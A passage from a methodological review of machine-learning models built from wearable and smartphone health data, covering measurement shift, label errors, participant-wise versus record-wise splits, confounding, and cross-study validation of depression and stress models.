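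This explains a result that seems to contradict the rest of the evidence. Hearn, Van den Eynde and colleagues (2023), in *Data Quality Degradation on Prediction Models*, artificially degraded one day of heart-rate and step data from 21 healthy young men by adding gaps, noise or an upward bias of up to 150%. They used random forests to predict an index of how much a man's heart rate rises in heavy exercise relative to the rise expected at his age. The prediction error stayed stable with up to about 20% noise or missing data, and bias had no effect at any level. Hearn and colleagues conclude that the lower accuracy of consumer wearables may not rule out their use in prediction models.

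The researchers fitted and tested a new model within each damaged dataset, so training and testing always shared the bias. A decision tree that used to split people at a heart rate of 60 can split them at 70 if every reading is 10 beats too high. The simulation supports the claim that developers can build a model on biased data, but it did not test a model built on one device with data from another. It is also a weak test of stability, because even on undamaged data the model did only slightly better than predicting the average for everyone (a typical error of 0.079 against 0.085), and the index came from the same heart-rate data as the predictors.

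An offset also becomes harmful when a population uses several devices. Someone who walks 3,000 steps with the new watch gets the same count as someone who walks 5,000 with the old one, so the model cannot rank them correctly. Subtracting each person's own earlier baseline removes any constant offset, though a software update after the baseline is measured would look like a change in the body. *Real-time infection prediction with wearable physiological monitoring and AI*, a study of military personnel, found that changes from a person's baseline were very important for detecting infection.

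*Predicting Deterioration from Wearable Sensor Data in People with Mild COVID-19* claims that its algorithms still apply when the device changes because they use only simple values that any device can report. This is plausible for heart rate in beats per minute but much less so for step counts or heart rate variability. The study used two devices, a chest patch and a Garmin watch, which provides little support for a claim about all devices.

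Skin tone can create a measurement shift between people who wear the same watch. Melanin absorbs light, so the optical signal from darker skin tends to be weaker relative to the noise. The best-documented case is the pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates blood oxygen by shining light through a finger. Comparisons with blood samples have shown that it overestimates oxygen more often in Black patients than in white ones. The evidence for heart rate at the wrist is more mixed. Apple's hypertension study excluded Black participants more often than white ones for lack of usable data. Possible reasons include weaker optical signals, missed cuff readings and fewer days of wear. If readings are noisier on darker skin, a model fitted mostly to white participants would be overconfident for Black users, as in the third row of the table.

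Developers can estimate such effects before deployment. *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity* (Luijken, Song and Groenwold, 2022) proposes choosing a predictor that clinics will measure differently, estimating the size of the difference from the literature, and simulating it in the validation data. Its example is a diabetes model validated with measured height and weight, which patients would report themselves in practice. In separate simulations, the AUROC was 0.74 with identical measurement and as low as 0.58 with different measurement.

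### One stress test on four devices

Amin, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Stress Detection Reproducibility to Consumer Wearable Sensors*, separated the effect of the device from differences between people by putting several devices on the same 35 students. The students rested for ten minutes and then did three stressful tasks: counting backwards in sevens, hearing sudden loud noises and holding a hand in ice water. They wore a Biopac laboratory system, a Polar chest strap, a Garmin watch and an Empatica E4, a research wristband that also measures skin conductance, which rises with sweating.

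The researchers tested two kinds of model. One was trained on the new study, predicting each student from the other students' data. The other was a tool they had trained on earlier studies, using heart data from Polar straps and skin conductance from E4 wristbands. The table gives the median AUROC across students for telling mental arithmetic from rest.

| Device and signals | Trained within the study | Pre-trained tool |
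|---|---|---|
| Biopac, heart and skin | 1.00 | 0.999 |
| Polar, heart only | 0.954 | 0.961 |
| Garmin, heart only | 0.961 | 0.968 |
| Empatica E4, heart only | 0.905 | 0.913 |
| Empatica E4, heart and skin | 0.953 | 0.723 |

The fall from 0.953 to 0.723 probably came from the E4 wristband's skin conductance data. The wristband's heart data worked by themselves. The students and the task cannot explain the fall, because the Biopac recorded the same students during the same task. Nor was the device unfamiliar, since the tool had learned skin conductance from the same type of wristband, and it did well even on the Garmin and the Biopac, which were new to it. Amin and colleagues suggest that the quality of E4 data varies from one deployment to the next, and they cite reports of electrodes losing contact when the wearer moves.

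The way the tool prepares its data fits this explanation. It expresses heart rate relative to each person's own average and spread, which cancels constant offsets and differences in scale between devices. It rescales skin conductance so that each person's lowest value is 0 and highest is 1. A single false spike that survives filtering would become the 1 and squeeze the real values towards 0. Amin and colleagues did not test this, and the numbers are uncertain. With the pre-trained tool, the middle half of the students had AUROCs from 0.40 to 0.96, so it did worse than chance for at least a quarter of the students.

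### Realigning the data without labels

When only the measurement process has changed, a model can in principle be repaired without knowing who is ill in the new population. Eastwood and colleagues store a histogram of each feature that a neural network extracts from the study data. After deployment, they adjust the layers that extract the features until the histograms for the new, unlabelled data match the stored ones, without changing the final classifying layer.

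A simple version of the idea is to match the averages of a single predictor. If resting heart rate averaged 65 in the study and averages 70 on the new watch, the hospital subtracts 5 from every reading. This is correct if the watch reads 5 beats too high, but if the new patients are less fit or more often infected, the subtraction removes the information that the model needs. Matching is therefore safest when the same people have worn both devices, since any difference must then come from the devices.

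Kwon, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *When Wellness Stress Detection Enters Healthcare Workflows*, tested four methods of this general kind on three public stress datasets, all recorded with the Empatica E4 wristband. They trained on two datasets and tested on the third. The AUROC was about 0.90 when the test set was WESAD, a laboratory dataset, but 0.52 to 0.57 when it was either of the others. None of the four methods raised a weak result to a usable level, even though Kwon and colleagues chose the settings for two of them using the test labels, which favours those methods. Because the wristband was the same throughout, the datasets differed largely in the situations they recorded and in what they counted as stress.

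### When the study's diagnosis is not the clinic's

In WESAD, data are labeled "stress" if they were recorded during a stressful part of the experiment. In the third dataset, the label means that hospital nurses remembered a period of their shift as highly stressful. Methods that realign predictors cannot correct this difference because they do not use the outcomes. Kwon and colleagues therefore warn that, because the nurses' labels are sparse and retrospective, the failure cannot be attributed to their physiology alone.

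Infection studies have a milder version of this problem. The military study took its labels from daily self-reported surveys and anchored them to COVID-19 tests, which seemed more objective. But test results exist only for people who took a test. In *Passive detection of COVID-19 with wearable sensors and explainable machine learning algorithms*, Gadaleta, Radin and colleagues (2021) enrolled 38,911 people, of whom 1,118 reported a positive test and 7,032 a negative one. The other 79% had no reported result. People often get tested because they feel ill, so a model trained on tested people may not recognise infections without symptoms.

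Studies of depression usually use a questionnaire score in place of a diagnosis. Suppose a cut-off on the score correctly labels 85% of depressed people as depressed and wrongly labels 15% of the others as depressed, and that these errors are unrelated to the predictors. Among people with true risk p, the share labelled depressed is then 0.85p + 0.15(1 − p), or 0.15 + 0.7p. The table applies this formula to the 1,000 invented people with four levels of risk.

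| True risk | People | Risk that a model learns from the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 15.7% |
| 5% | 300 | 18.5% |
| 30% | 100 | 36% |
| 50% | 100 | 50% |

The model predicts 220 cases when there are 100, though it still ranks people well. Its AUROC is 0.88 against a clinical interview but only 0.64 against the study's own labels. Random errors in the labels can make a model look worse than it is.

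Errors in the recorded diagnosis can make a model look more accurate than it is if they are related to the predictors. Depression questionnaires usually include questions about tiredness and poor sleep, which arthritis can also cause. In an extreme case, a study of 1,000 people includes 100 with depression and 100 with arthritis but not depression. All 200 walk little and score above the questionnaire's cut-off, and the other 800 walk more and score below it. A model that flags low step counts would then agree perfectly with the questionnaire, but half of its alerts would be wrong in a clinic that diagnoses depression by interview.

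Even when blood pressure is measured precisely, the diagnosis depends on how a study defines hypertension. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues point out that one study may use a blood pressure threshold and another the use of blood pressure drugs. Thresholds also differ. Apple's validation study counted home readings of 130/80 and above as hypertension, but guidelines in several countries, including Japan, start at 135/85 for home readings. Under the higher cut-off, only the 281 people in Apple's top blood pressure category have hypertension. They received 151 of the 340 alerts, so the positive predictive value falls from 71% to 44%, although the alerts are the same.

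<!-- Note for the editor, not for print: the brief asked for the hospital-to-wearable infection study (Feng and colleagues, S6; AUROC 0.52 to 0.74). It is left out because the retrieval tool marked the article "not to be used" and nothing shows that its abstract is exempt. If it may be used, it belongs under "Realigning the data without labels". -->

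## Models that learn the participants instead of the disease

Repeated measurements, like errors in labels, can make a model look better than it is. Phone and watch studies collect up to thousands of records from each participant. One person's records resemble each other more than they resemble anyone else's, because people differ in stable ways, such as the pitch of their voice or their usual walking speed. A model can use these differences to identify a participant. If the training data contain that participant's diagnosis, the model can then produce the right answer without having learned anything about the disease.

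### How recognition replaces diagnosis

Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, give an example with four people. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres a second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Each contributes ten records, and a model predicts the disease from walking speed. A record-wise split puts records of the same person at the same speed in both the training and test data, so the model classifies every test record correctly. Under a participant-wise split, the model can learn only that patients tend to walk more slowly. That rule is right for the fastest and slowest of the four and wrong for the two in between, so accuracy is about 50%, and similar accuracy could be expected for new patients.

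Sensor data often make people easy to identify. In *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism*, a classifier distinguished the children by their movements without error. Ugail, Wirt and Howard (2026), in *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features*, could recognise people from recordings of the brain's electrical activity (EEG) made months apart. *Open Data Sharing in Clinical Research and Participants Privacy* (2025) reviewed studies that matched de-identified fitness-tracker data to individuals, and all of them reported high accuracy.

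The effect on measured performance can be large. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (Datta and Miranda Soberanis, 2026) compared the two splits on public collections of voice recordings. One collection has 195 recordings from 32 people, 24 of whom have Parkinson's disease. Switching to the participant-wise split, with nothing else changed, lowered the AUROC for detecting the disease from 0.89 to 0.69. The size of the drop is uncertain because the collection has only eight healthy people, and another participant-wise procedure gave 0.78.

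The second collection has 5,875 recordings that 42 patients made at home, and the task was to predict how severe their symptoms were. R², the share of the variation that a model explains, fell from 0.105 to −0.037. A negative value means the model did worse than predicting the average for everybody. Age, which differs between patients but hardly changes within one patient's recordings, contributed most to the predictions. Datta and Miranda Soberanis conclude that the record-wise model had largely learned who each patient was.

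A record-wise split can also understate a model's error when identity does not reveal the answer. Saeb and colleagues used phone motion data from 30 people to recognise six activities, such as walking and climbing stairs. The error was about 2% under a record-wise split, regardless of the number of people. Under a participant-wise split, it was 27% with two people and about 7% with thirty. Everybody did all six activities, so identity could not reveal the activity. The record-wise error was lower because the model had trained on examples of how each test participant walks or climbs stairs. An estimate of 2% may be about right for someone who has supplied labelled examples, but it is much too low for a new user.

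### A permutation test for recognition

Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, devised a test that measures how much of a record-wise result comes from identifying people. It has four steps:

1. Split the records at random into a training half and a test half, so that participants have records in both.
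2. Shuffle the diagnoses among the participants, moving all of a person's records together. Someone whose new label is "ill" is then ill in both halves.
3. Train the model on the shuffled labels and compute its AUROC on the test half.
4. Repeat the shuffling, training and testing many times. The researchers did so 1,000 times.

Because the shuffled diagnoses have nothing to do with the disease, the AUROCs would centre on 0.5 if the model could not identify people. The further the centre is above 0.5, the more the model gains from identifying them. If the AUROC with the real diagnoses is far above the shuffled results, the model has also learned something about the disease, but if it is in the middle of them, there is little sign that it has.

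The main data came from mPower, an iPhone study of Parkinson's disease that began in March 2015. *Crowdsourcing digital health measures to predict Parkinson’s disease severity* explains that any adult in the United States could join by downloading the app and passing a short quiz about the study. Participants reported their own diagnosis and repeatedly did tasks such as saying "aaah" for ten seconds or tapping the screen with two fingers.

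For 22 participants with at least 100 voice recordings each, the AUROCs with shuffled diagnoses centred on 0.95, and the AUROC with the real diagnoses fell in the middle of them. A researcher who saw only the real result would have thought the model was excellent at detecting Parkinson's disease, although it was mostly identifying the participants by their voices. The tapping model for 22 participants also identified people, but its real AUROC was in the upper tail of the shuffled results, so it had learned something about the disease too.

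The shuffled AUROCs fell in larger groups, which had up to 240 people for voice and 290 for tapping. Chaibub Neto and colleagues attribute this to the number of people, since it is harder to tell 240 voices apart than 22. But the larger groups also required fewer recordings per person (10 instead of 100), which makes identification harder too, so the comparison doesn't separate the two causes. The test works only when each participant has a single, fixed diagnosis, so it can't be applied directly to a condition such as stress, which the same person has on some days and not on others.

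### Age and sex in the mPower data

A model can also learn traits that differ between ill and well participants. *Exploring Test-Retest Reliability and Longitudinal Stability of Digital Biomarkers for Parkinson Disease* found that the healthy mPower participants were younger and more often male than those with Parkinson's disease. Age affects how people walk, speak and tap, so a model can separate the two groups partly by detecting age.

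A participant-wise split does not reveal this problem. Suppose that 80% of the patients in a study are over 60, compared with 20% of the healthy participants, and that a model detects only whether someone is over 60. It flags everyone over 60, which gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 80% and an AUROC of 0.80. The result is the same for held-out participants, because they come from the same study. In a clinic where every patient is over 60, the model flags everybody and its AUROC is 0.5. Unlike a participant's identity, a trait can help a model classify new people, but only in populations where the trait is related to the disease in the same way.

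Parkinson's disease is more common in older people, so a model may reasonably use age, but recruitment for mPower changed the relation between age and the disease. *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding in machine learning* (2018) assumes that younger people are more likely to enrol because they tend to be more comfortable with technology. If the disease gives older patients a reason to join anyway, the enrolment rate of the ill relative to the healthy is higher at older ages, and the study exaggerates how much risk rises with age.

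Researchers can measure this confounding with a variant of the permutation test that shuffles diagnoses only among people of the same sex and age group. Any performance that remains above chance must come from age and sex. The measured amount depends on how finely they divide age. In *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health* (2018), the test missed much of the confounding with two age groups and detected slightly more with four groups than with three.

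For their identity test, Chaibub Neto and colleagues used only men and paired each patient with a healthy man of exactly the same age, so age and sex cannot explain the AUROC of 0.95. This left them with only a few hundred of mPower's thousands of participants, and they learned nothing about women. A less wasteful method is to express each measurement relative to people of similar age and the same sex. *Voice-Based Detection of Parkinson’s Disease Using Machine and Deep Learning Approaches* reports that Momeni and colleagues did this with mPower voice data and improved accuracy by 9.5%.

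### Seven app datasets

The Parkinson's disease studies used small groups. In *Practical approaches in evaluating validation and biases of machine learning*, Allgaier and Pryss (2024) examined larger datasets in which users of health apps answered the same questionnaire repeatedly. Two datasets concern tinnitus (ringing in the ears), one concerns COVID-19 symptoms, and four come from an app about health during the pandemic. For each dataset, a random forest used a person's current answers to predict which of four or five categories one of their next answers would fall into.

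The researchers sorted users by the date they signed up, trained on the earliest 80% and tested on the latest 20%. This imitates deployment, in which a finished model meets people who join later. Within the training data they compared four ways of splitting:

- Time-cut ignores who gave an answer and divides the questionnaires by date, so the same person can be on both sides. It is a record-based split.
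- User-cut divides the users into five groups and holds out one group at a time.
- Average-user does the same but replaces each answer with the user's typical answer up to that point.
- User-wise trains a separate model for each person with at least ten questionnaires, using the first 80% of them and testing on the rest.

The table gives weighted F1 scores as percentages. A weighted F1 score is the average of the F1 scores for each category, weighted by category size. "Validation" is the estimate from the training data, and "test" is the result on the latest 20% of users.

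| Dataset | Users | Time-cut: validation | Time-cut: test | User-cut: validation | User-cut: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrackYourTinnitus | 3,303 | 58.70 | 57.26 | 54.88 | 56.26 |
| UNITI (tinnitus) | 763 | 58.30 | 53.07 | 55.81 | 52.00 |
| Corona Check | 13,763 | 77.57 | 67.98 | 76.80 | 67.54 |
| Mental health, adults | 1,474 | 69.87 | 63.05 | 65.80 | 61.79 |
| Mental health, adolescents | 111 | 98.89 | 98.18 | 98.85 | 97.63 |
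| Physical health, adults | 953 | 53.25 | 45.97 | 47.79 | 45.38 |
| Stress | 374 | 57.47 | 53.15 | 54.73 | 51.32 |

In the physical-health data, the record-based estimate was 7.3 points too high and the participant-based estimate was 2.4 points too high. Averaged over the seven datasets, the overestimates were 5.1 and 3.2 points, so splitting by participant removed well under half of the average overestimate.

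Corona Check shows that leakage cannot be the whole cause, because both estimates were more than nine points too high. The latest users joined at a different stage of the pandemic from the earliest ones, which could have changed the relation between symptoms and later answers. The app also lets people create a new user each time they fill in a questionnaire, so a split by user can still put the same person on both sides. Allgaier and Pryss suspect overfitting, though a single small decision tree showed the same drop.

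Participant-wise splits can also fail in other datasets when one person's data appears under two IDs. *IMU-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for wrist motion sensors, reports a public dataset in which participant 48's data is an exact copy of participant 46's. The original split put one in the training data and the other in the test data. Every model the benchmark's developers trained was most accurate on the duplicated test participant, at 88% to 100%, compared with 38% to 88% on the other five test participants.

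Allgaier and Pryss also compared the approaches with simple baselines without machine learning. One predicts that a user's next answer will equal their last one, and another uses the average of all their earlier answers. Two more do the same with the answers of all users together. To rank the eight approaches, the researchers took the F1 on the test data and subtracted half the standard deviation of F1 across the training folds to penalize unstable results.

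| Approach | Average rank over the seven datasets |
|---|---|
| Time-cut | 2.29 |
| User's last answer | 3.29 |
| User's average answer | 3.57 |
| User-cut | 3.57 |
| Average-user | 3.86 |
| User-wise | 4.33 |
| Last answer of any user | 6.86 |
| Average answer of all users | 7.71 |

Predicting that a participant would repeat their last answer worked about as well as random forests of 100 trees. The forests had default settings, so a tuned model might have done better, but the baseline takes almost no computation.

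The record-based approach ranked first even though its estimates were the most inflated, partly because the scoring formula penalizes variation between folds to reward robustness. In the physical-health data, the F1 varied less between folds under the record-based split (a standard deviation of 1.06 points, against 2.24) because the same people appeared in every fold, which hid differences between people. Its penalty was therefore 0.6 points smaller.

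The record-based approach also had a higher F1 on the test data in all seven datasets, by one point on average. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that both approaches ended with the same model trained on all the training users, with only the penalty able to differ. Either way, the record-based split harmed the estimate more than the model. A record-based split can still harm the model when developers use it to choose between candidates, because it favours those that best identify people. Allgaier and Pryss fixed all settings in advance, so their comparison could not show this.

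### The dispute over participant-wise splits

The paper by Saeb and colleagues set off a debate with one of its reviewers, the mathematician Max Little. Their argument can be set out in four steps:

1. A test is informative if the test data differ from the training data in the same way as future data will.
2. A diagnostic model will be used on people who were not in the study.
3. A record-wise split puts the same people in the training and test data, so the two are not independent, and the model can score well by identifying people.
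4. Diagnostic models therefore need a participant-wise split.

In *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017), Little accepts that complex models can exploit participants' identities, but argues that records can cluster by person and still be independent draws from one overall mixture. In the home voice recordings he examined, the average correlation between successive recordings of the same person was only 0.06.

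That figure measures whether successive recordings deviate together from the person's own average, not how much the recordings have in common because they come from the same person. Suppose people's averages vary with a standard deviation of 1, and each person's records vary around their average with a standard deviation of 0.5. Two records from one person then have a correlation of 1 / (1 + 0.25), or 0.8, across the population, even if the serial correlation is zero. Little's independence holds if future records come from the same people as the study's records, but a diagnostic model's future records come from different people.

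His second objection is that holding out a whole person removes part of the pattern from the training data, so the model underfits and the estimate comes out too pessimistic. Underfitting does occur. In the activity data, the error fell from 27% to 7% as more people joined the training data. But a new patient is also missing from the training data, so the pessimistic figure is the relevant one for a model trained on that many people. Underfitting also cannot explain the mPower result, in which models reached an AUROC of 0.95 on diagnoses that the researchers had shuffled. Little's own example came from the home recordings in which Datta and Miranda Soberanis later found an R² below zero for new patients.

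Little's last objection is the most persuasive. He warns that a participant-wise split doesn't remove other confounders, and that people might trust a result merely because it used one. His example is a dataset in which all the healthy people are younger than the ill ones, which is close to what happened in mPower. He proposes running both splits and treating a large gap between their results as a warning.

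Saeb and colleagues reply that, in a small study with a record-wise split, a model could diagnose Parkinson's disease from the length of people's noses. They agree that even a participant-wise split can give overly optimistic results, since developers who see all the data may adjust the model to fit it. They have the better argument about which split to use for diagnosis.

Gaël Varoquaux, the other reviewer, cautions against holding out one person at a time, because a test set that small measures error poorly. If each person has a single diagnosis, an AUROC cannot be computed from one person's records, because it requires both ill and well people. He recommends repeatedly drawing test sets of 10% to 20% of the data.

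### New people or people the model already knows

Some models are meant for people whose earlier data they already have, such as an app that predicts tomorrow's pain for a regular user. Such a model may legitimately learn what is typical of each person, and it should be tested on each person's later records, held out from training. A random record-wise split is still wrong because it lets the model use a person's future answers to predict earlier ones. IMU-Bench avoids this in one of its tests by training on the first 80% of each recording, evaluating on the last 20%, and dropping the data at the boundary.

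*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) defines leakage as information that reaches a model during development but would not be available for the prediction it is meant to make. By this definition, whether a split is leaky depends on the claim it is used to support. *A wearable electrical hemodynamic imaging ring* (2026), on cuffless blood pressure monitoring, uses a split in which every person contributes to both the training and the test data. It defends this split as a way to compare modelling methods within a fixed group, and it tests generalisation separately. That defence works for the comparison, but the resulting accuracy would be weak evidence of how well the ring works for a new user.

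The two uses also need different baselines. A model for known users should predict better than repeating the user's last answer, since that answer will be available. A new user has no last answer, so the fair comparison is with the average of other people's answers. Developers of many apps need both tests, because every user is new at first.

### How common the error still is

In 2017, Saeb and colleagues reviewed 62 studies that used phones or wearables to predict clinical outcomes, and 28 of them (45%) used a record-wise split. The median error was 5.6% in the record-wise studies and 13% in the participant-wise ones. The studies had different tasks, so not all of this gap comes from the split.

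The proportion has hardly changed since. *Machine Learning Frameworks for Wearable-Based Stress Modeling in Naturalistic Settings* (Sharma, Janakiraman and Chen, 2026) reviewed 34 studies published between 2017 and April 2024. Leakage between participants was a relevant concern for 28 of them, and 13 of those (46%) did not explicitly address it, though some may have split their data correctly without saying so. Suspiciously good results do not reliably indicate leakage. Two of the 34 studies reported an accuracy of 100%, and the reviewers judged that one had possible leakage and the other had none that was obvious. In the review's tables, only 11 of the 30 studies for which a baseline made sense reported one.

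Schizophrenia detection from EEG has the same problem. Racz and Csukly (2026), in *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection*, examined 95 papers and found that 41 had put segments of the same person's recording in both training and test data. Seven analyses in these papers compared this leaky split with one that held out whole people, using the same data, and average accuracy fell from 99% to 88% when whole people were held out. Racz and Csukly then ran three kinds of model on three public datasets. Accuracy was higher under the leaky split every time, by 4 to 33 percentage points. For one of the three, a recent foundation model (a large network pre-trained on many hours of EEG), the average increase was 23 points.

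Both reviews appeared in the summer of 2026 but cover earlier papers, so they can't show whether practice has improved in the last year or two. Reuse of small datasets adds to the problem in Parkinson's disease research. *Applications of machine learning for computer-aided diagnosis of Parkinson’s disease* found that 28 of 47 voice papers used the same dataset of 31 people, and that the same speech samples often appeared in both training and test sets.

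### Thousands of records from a few dozen people

Splitting the data correctly does not make up for a small sample. *Smartphone-Based Digital Phenotyping Across Health Conditions* reviewed 65 studies with a median of 52 participants. Each study may have had thousands of records, but if each person has one diagnosis, there are only as many independent cases as people.

In *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, Alve (2026) simulated studies of 20 to 80 people in which the illness had no effect on the data. A test at the usual 5% level should find an effect in about 5% of such studies. A test that treated every stretch of data as independent found an effect in 70% to 80% of them, even though the data were split by participant. Alve's alternative test, which shuffles the diagnoses among participants and repeats the whole analysis after each shuffle, found an effect in 2.5% to 10% of studies.

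Each shuffle has to repeat the choice of model. When Alve picked the best of eight candidate models and then tested only that one, the rate of false findings was 24%, compared with 4% when every shuffle repeated the selection. Chaibub Neto and colleagues use a similar test to measure how far a record-wise result depends on identifying people, while Alve's test checks whether a participant-wise result could be due to chance.

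Alve applied the method to two public datasets. In the first, wrist movement distinguished 23 patients with depression from 32 healthy people with an AUROC of 0.93, which chance would rarely produce (p = 0.005). Some patients were in hospital, which could itself change how much people move, but the result held without them. In the second, phone data from 38 students, seven of whom scored as depressed on a questionnaire, gave an AUROC of 0.64 (confidence interval 0.39 to 0.86). The model flagged one of the seven, and chance could easily explain the result (p = 0.17).

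## What happens when models are tested on another study's population

A participant-wise split tests a model on new people from the same study, who answered the same advertisement, wore the same device and filled in the same questionnaire as the people in the training data. Only a test on another study's participants removes these similarities, and researchers rarely run one. The systematic review *Wearable Technology and Machine Learning for Prediction of Performance-Based and Patient-Reported Outcome Measures* found only two studies with external validation. Many of the highest accuracies in the review come from studies of 15 people or fewer.

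Cross-study tests in mobile health mostly concern depression, stress, sleep and infections. Performance usually fell, often to near chance. The share of each drop caused by the change of population is hard to determine, because many tests also changed the device or questionnaire, and some models performed only slightly better than chance even in their original study.

### Depression at two universities

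The best-known test, *GLOBEM* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022), used phone and activity data from 534 students at two American universities. The students took part for ten weeks in the spring of 2018, 2019 or both, which gives four datasets. They filled in a short questionnaire every week, and the algorithms used the previous four weeks of data on location, phone use, activity and sleep to predict whether a student's answers indicated at least mild depression. Between 36% and 50% of students met that criterion, depending on the dataset.

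Nine of the 19 algorithms came from earlier papers on depression. Eight were general machine-learning methods, most designed to handle a change of dataset, and two were new.

Xu and colleagues first refitted the nine depression algorithms within each dataset and tested them on students left out of the fitting. For depression at the end of term, three of the nine had an average balanced accuracy of 0.72 to 0.75, and the other six had 0.52 to 0.57. The original papers had reported 0.79 to 0.86 for the five algorithms with comparable figures. For the weekly questionnaire, the best result was 0.59. Part of the gap arose because the comparison used only the kinds of sensor data that both universities had recorded. Xu and colleagues estimated that losing Bluetooth, calls and similar data lowered the results of two algorithms by about 7 percentage points.

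Refitting a model on each dataset tests the training method, since every dataset gets its own weights. To test the trained models themselves, Xu and colleagues trained them on some datasets and ran them unchanged on others. The table gives AUROCs for the weekly task. Reorder, one of the new algorithms, cuts a student's four weeks of data into ten pieces, shuffles them, and trains a neural network both to recover the order and to detect depression.

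| Method | One dataset left out | Other university | Other year | Same students, other year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models for each sensor, combined | 0.541 | 0.497 | 0.516 | 0.605 |
| Standard neural network | 0.516 | 0.498 | 0.520 | 0.517 |
| Reorder | 0.575 | 0.524 | 0.542 | 0.616 |

Outside the last column, no algorithm exceeded 0.575. Reorder's balanced accuracy on a left-out dataset was 0.552. If its sensitivity and specificity were both 55.2%, a flag would raise a student's probability of having at least mild depression from 42% to 47%, too little to act on.

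A summary table in the paper makes the loss look larger than it was. For the best of the older algorithms, it lists 0.749 within a dataset and 0.541 on a left-out dataset, and labels both as AUROCs for the weekly task. But 0.749 is also that algorithm's balanced accuracy on the end-of-term task, and nearly all the other figures in the within-dataset column match the end-of-term results too, so the column is probably a copying error. On the weekly task, the algorithm's balanced accuracy fell from 0.593 within a dataset to 0.520 on a new one. The paper did not test transfer on the end-of-term task, where the older algorithms worked best, because that task had too few labels for neural networks. The evidence of poor transfer therefore comes from a task that the models did poorly even within a dataset.

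### When the study site predicts the outcome

Students at the first university met the criterion for depression more often than those at the second (44% against 36% in 2018, and 50% against 38% in 2019). Consider a model that uses only a student's university and predicts a higher risk for everyone at the first one. If the other-year test pooled the two universities, this model would have an AUROC of about 0.55, compared with 0.542 for the best of the 19 algorithms.

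Models can easily learn to tell which site data came from. Xu and colleagues trained a small random forest to identify the dataset each student's data belonged to. Trained on 50 students, it was right 97% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It probably relied partly on differences in equipment, since the first university gave students Fitbits and the second inferred activity and sleep from their phones. When the researchers expressed each student's data relative to that student's own typical values, accuracy dropped to 68%.

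A depression model that does well on data pooled from several sites may have learned mostly how common depression is at each site. Testing it on a whole dataset left out of training keeps these differences from raising its score, because everyone in the test comes from the same place. The test on students from another university also used different equipment, which introduced a measurement shift, so its low scores cannot be attributed to the change of students alone.

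### The same people a year later

The best scores came from students who took part in both years. Xu and colleagues conclude that differences between people are a bigger obstacle than changes in the same person over time. That may be right, but the models may also have recognised returning students. Someone who was depressed one spring is more likely than others to be depressed the next, so a model could beat chance by recognising a student and repeating last year's answer. Students can be recognised from these data. Another random forest, given ten records from each of the 534 students, matched a further record to the right student 87% of the time. That task is easier than recognising someone after a year, because neighbouring records share up to three weeks of data.

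Only 81 students took part in both years, and the comparison lacks the obvious baseline of predicting depression from the previous year's questionnaire. Without it, we cannot tell whether the models learned a stable relation between behaviour and depression or only which students tend to be depressed.

*GLOBEM Dataset* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extended the work at one university to four springs, from 2018 to 2021, with 497 students and 18 algorithms. When the algorithms were trained on the first 80% of each student's records and tested on the rest, the best one had a balanced accuracy of 0.691. On a year left out of training, the same algorithm scored 0.502, and the best algorithm on that test, Reorder, scored 0.547. The fall from 0.691 combines the effects of two changes, because the first test used students whose earlier records were in the training data and the second used mostly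 new students in another year.

The four years also include an unusually large natural shift. After the pandemic began, daily steps fell by nearly half, and students visited fewer places and spent longer on their phones. Yet models trained on the years before the pandemic began and tested on the years after, or the reverse, scored up to 0.528, not much below the 0.547 for a left-out year. This is poor evidence that the models are robust to a pandemic, because their scores were already so close to chance that even a drastic change in behaviour could not lower them much.

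### Adding a very different study to the training data

Adler, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning for passive mental health symptom prediction*, tested whether data from one population can improve a model's predictions for another. They combined data from CrossCheck, in which 61 people with schizophrenia or a related illness carried a study phone for up to a year, and StudentLife, which followed 48 university students for ten weeks. The models predicted self-rated sleep quality and stress, each on a scale from 0 to 3.

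The researchers used gradient boosting to predict each person's answers from everybody else's data. They trained once on the person's own study and once on both studies, and repeated the comparison for 432 combinations of model settings. The training data always included the person's own study, so the design does not test transfer to an unseen study.

Combining the data made it easier to find a model that worked. For stress in CrossCheck, 86 of the 432 settings did significantly better than predicting the average when trained on both studies, against 28 when trained on CrossCheck alone. For sleep in StudentLife, the numbers were 35 and 19. After correction for multiple tests, none of the single-study models stayed significant, while between 2 and 60 of the combined ones did. But most settings never beat the average, and the lowest error was about the same with one study as with two. A team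 that tuned its model carefully would have gained little from the second study except a shorter search.

Adler and colleagues also measured how far the training data were from each new person. They trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart and computed the distance as 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is the classifier's error. The distance is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it is never wrong. When adding the second study brought the training data one unit closer to a person, the prediction error for that person fell by 0.07 (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.12). The relation is in the expected direction but weak, since reducing the distance from 2 to 0 would lower the error by only 0.14 points on a 3-point scale.

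Adler and colleagues then tried to reduce the distance between the training data and the new person's data by training only on the records most similar to that person's. The distributions became more alike, but predictions generally got worse, except for stress in CrossCheck. They infer that the relation between behaviour and symptoms varies from person to person, which would be a concept shift. However, their method also discarded most of the training data. The smallest models were trained on five records, and any method would struggle with so few.

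The outcomes did not match well either. CrossCheck participants rated how stressed they had been feeling from "not at all" to "extremely", while StudentLife participants chose among five descriptions that ran from "a little stressed" to "feeling great". The researchers rescaled both to the same range, but a 2 in one study may not mean the same thing as a 2 in the other. Only 15 students had answered often enough to be included in the sleep test, and only nine in the stress test.

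### Infections in four large cohorts

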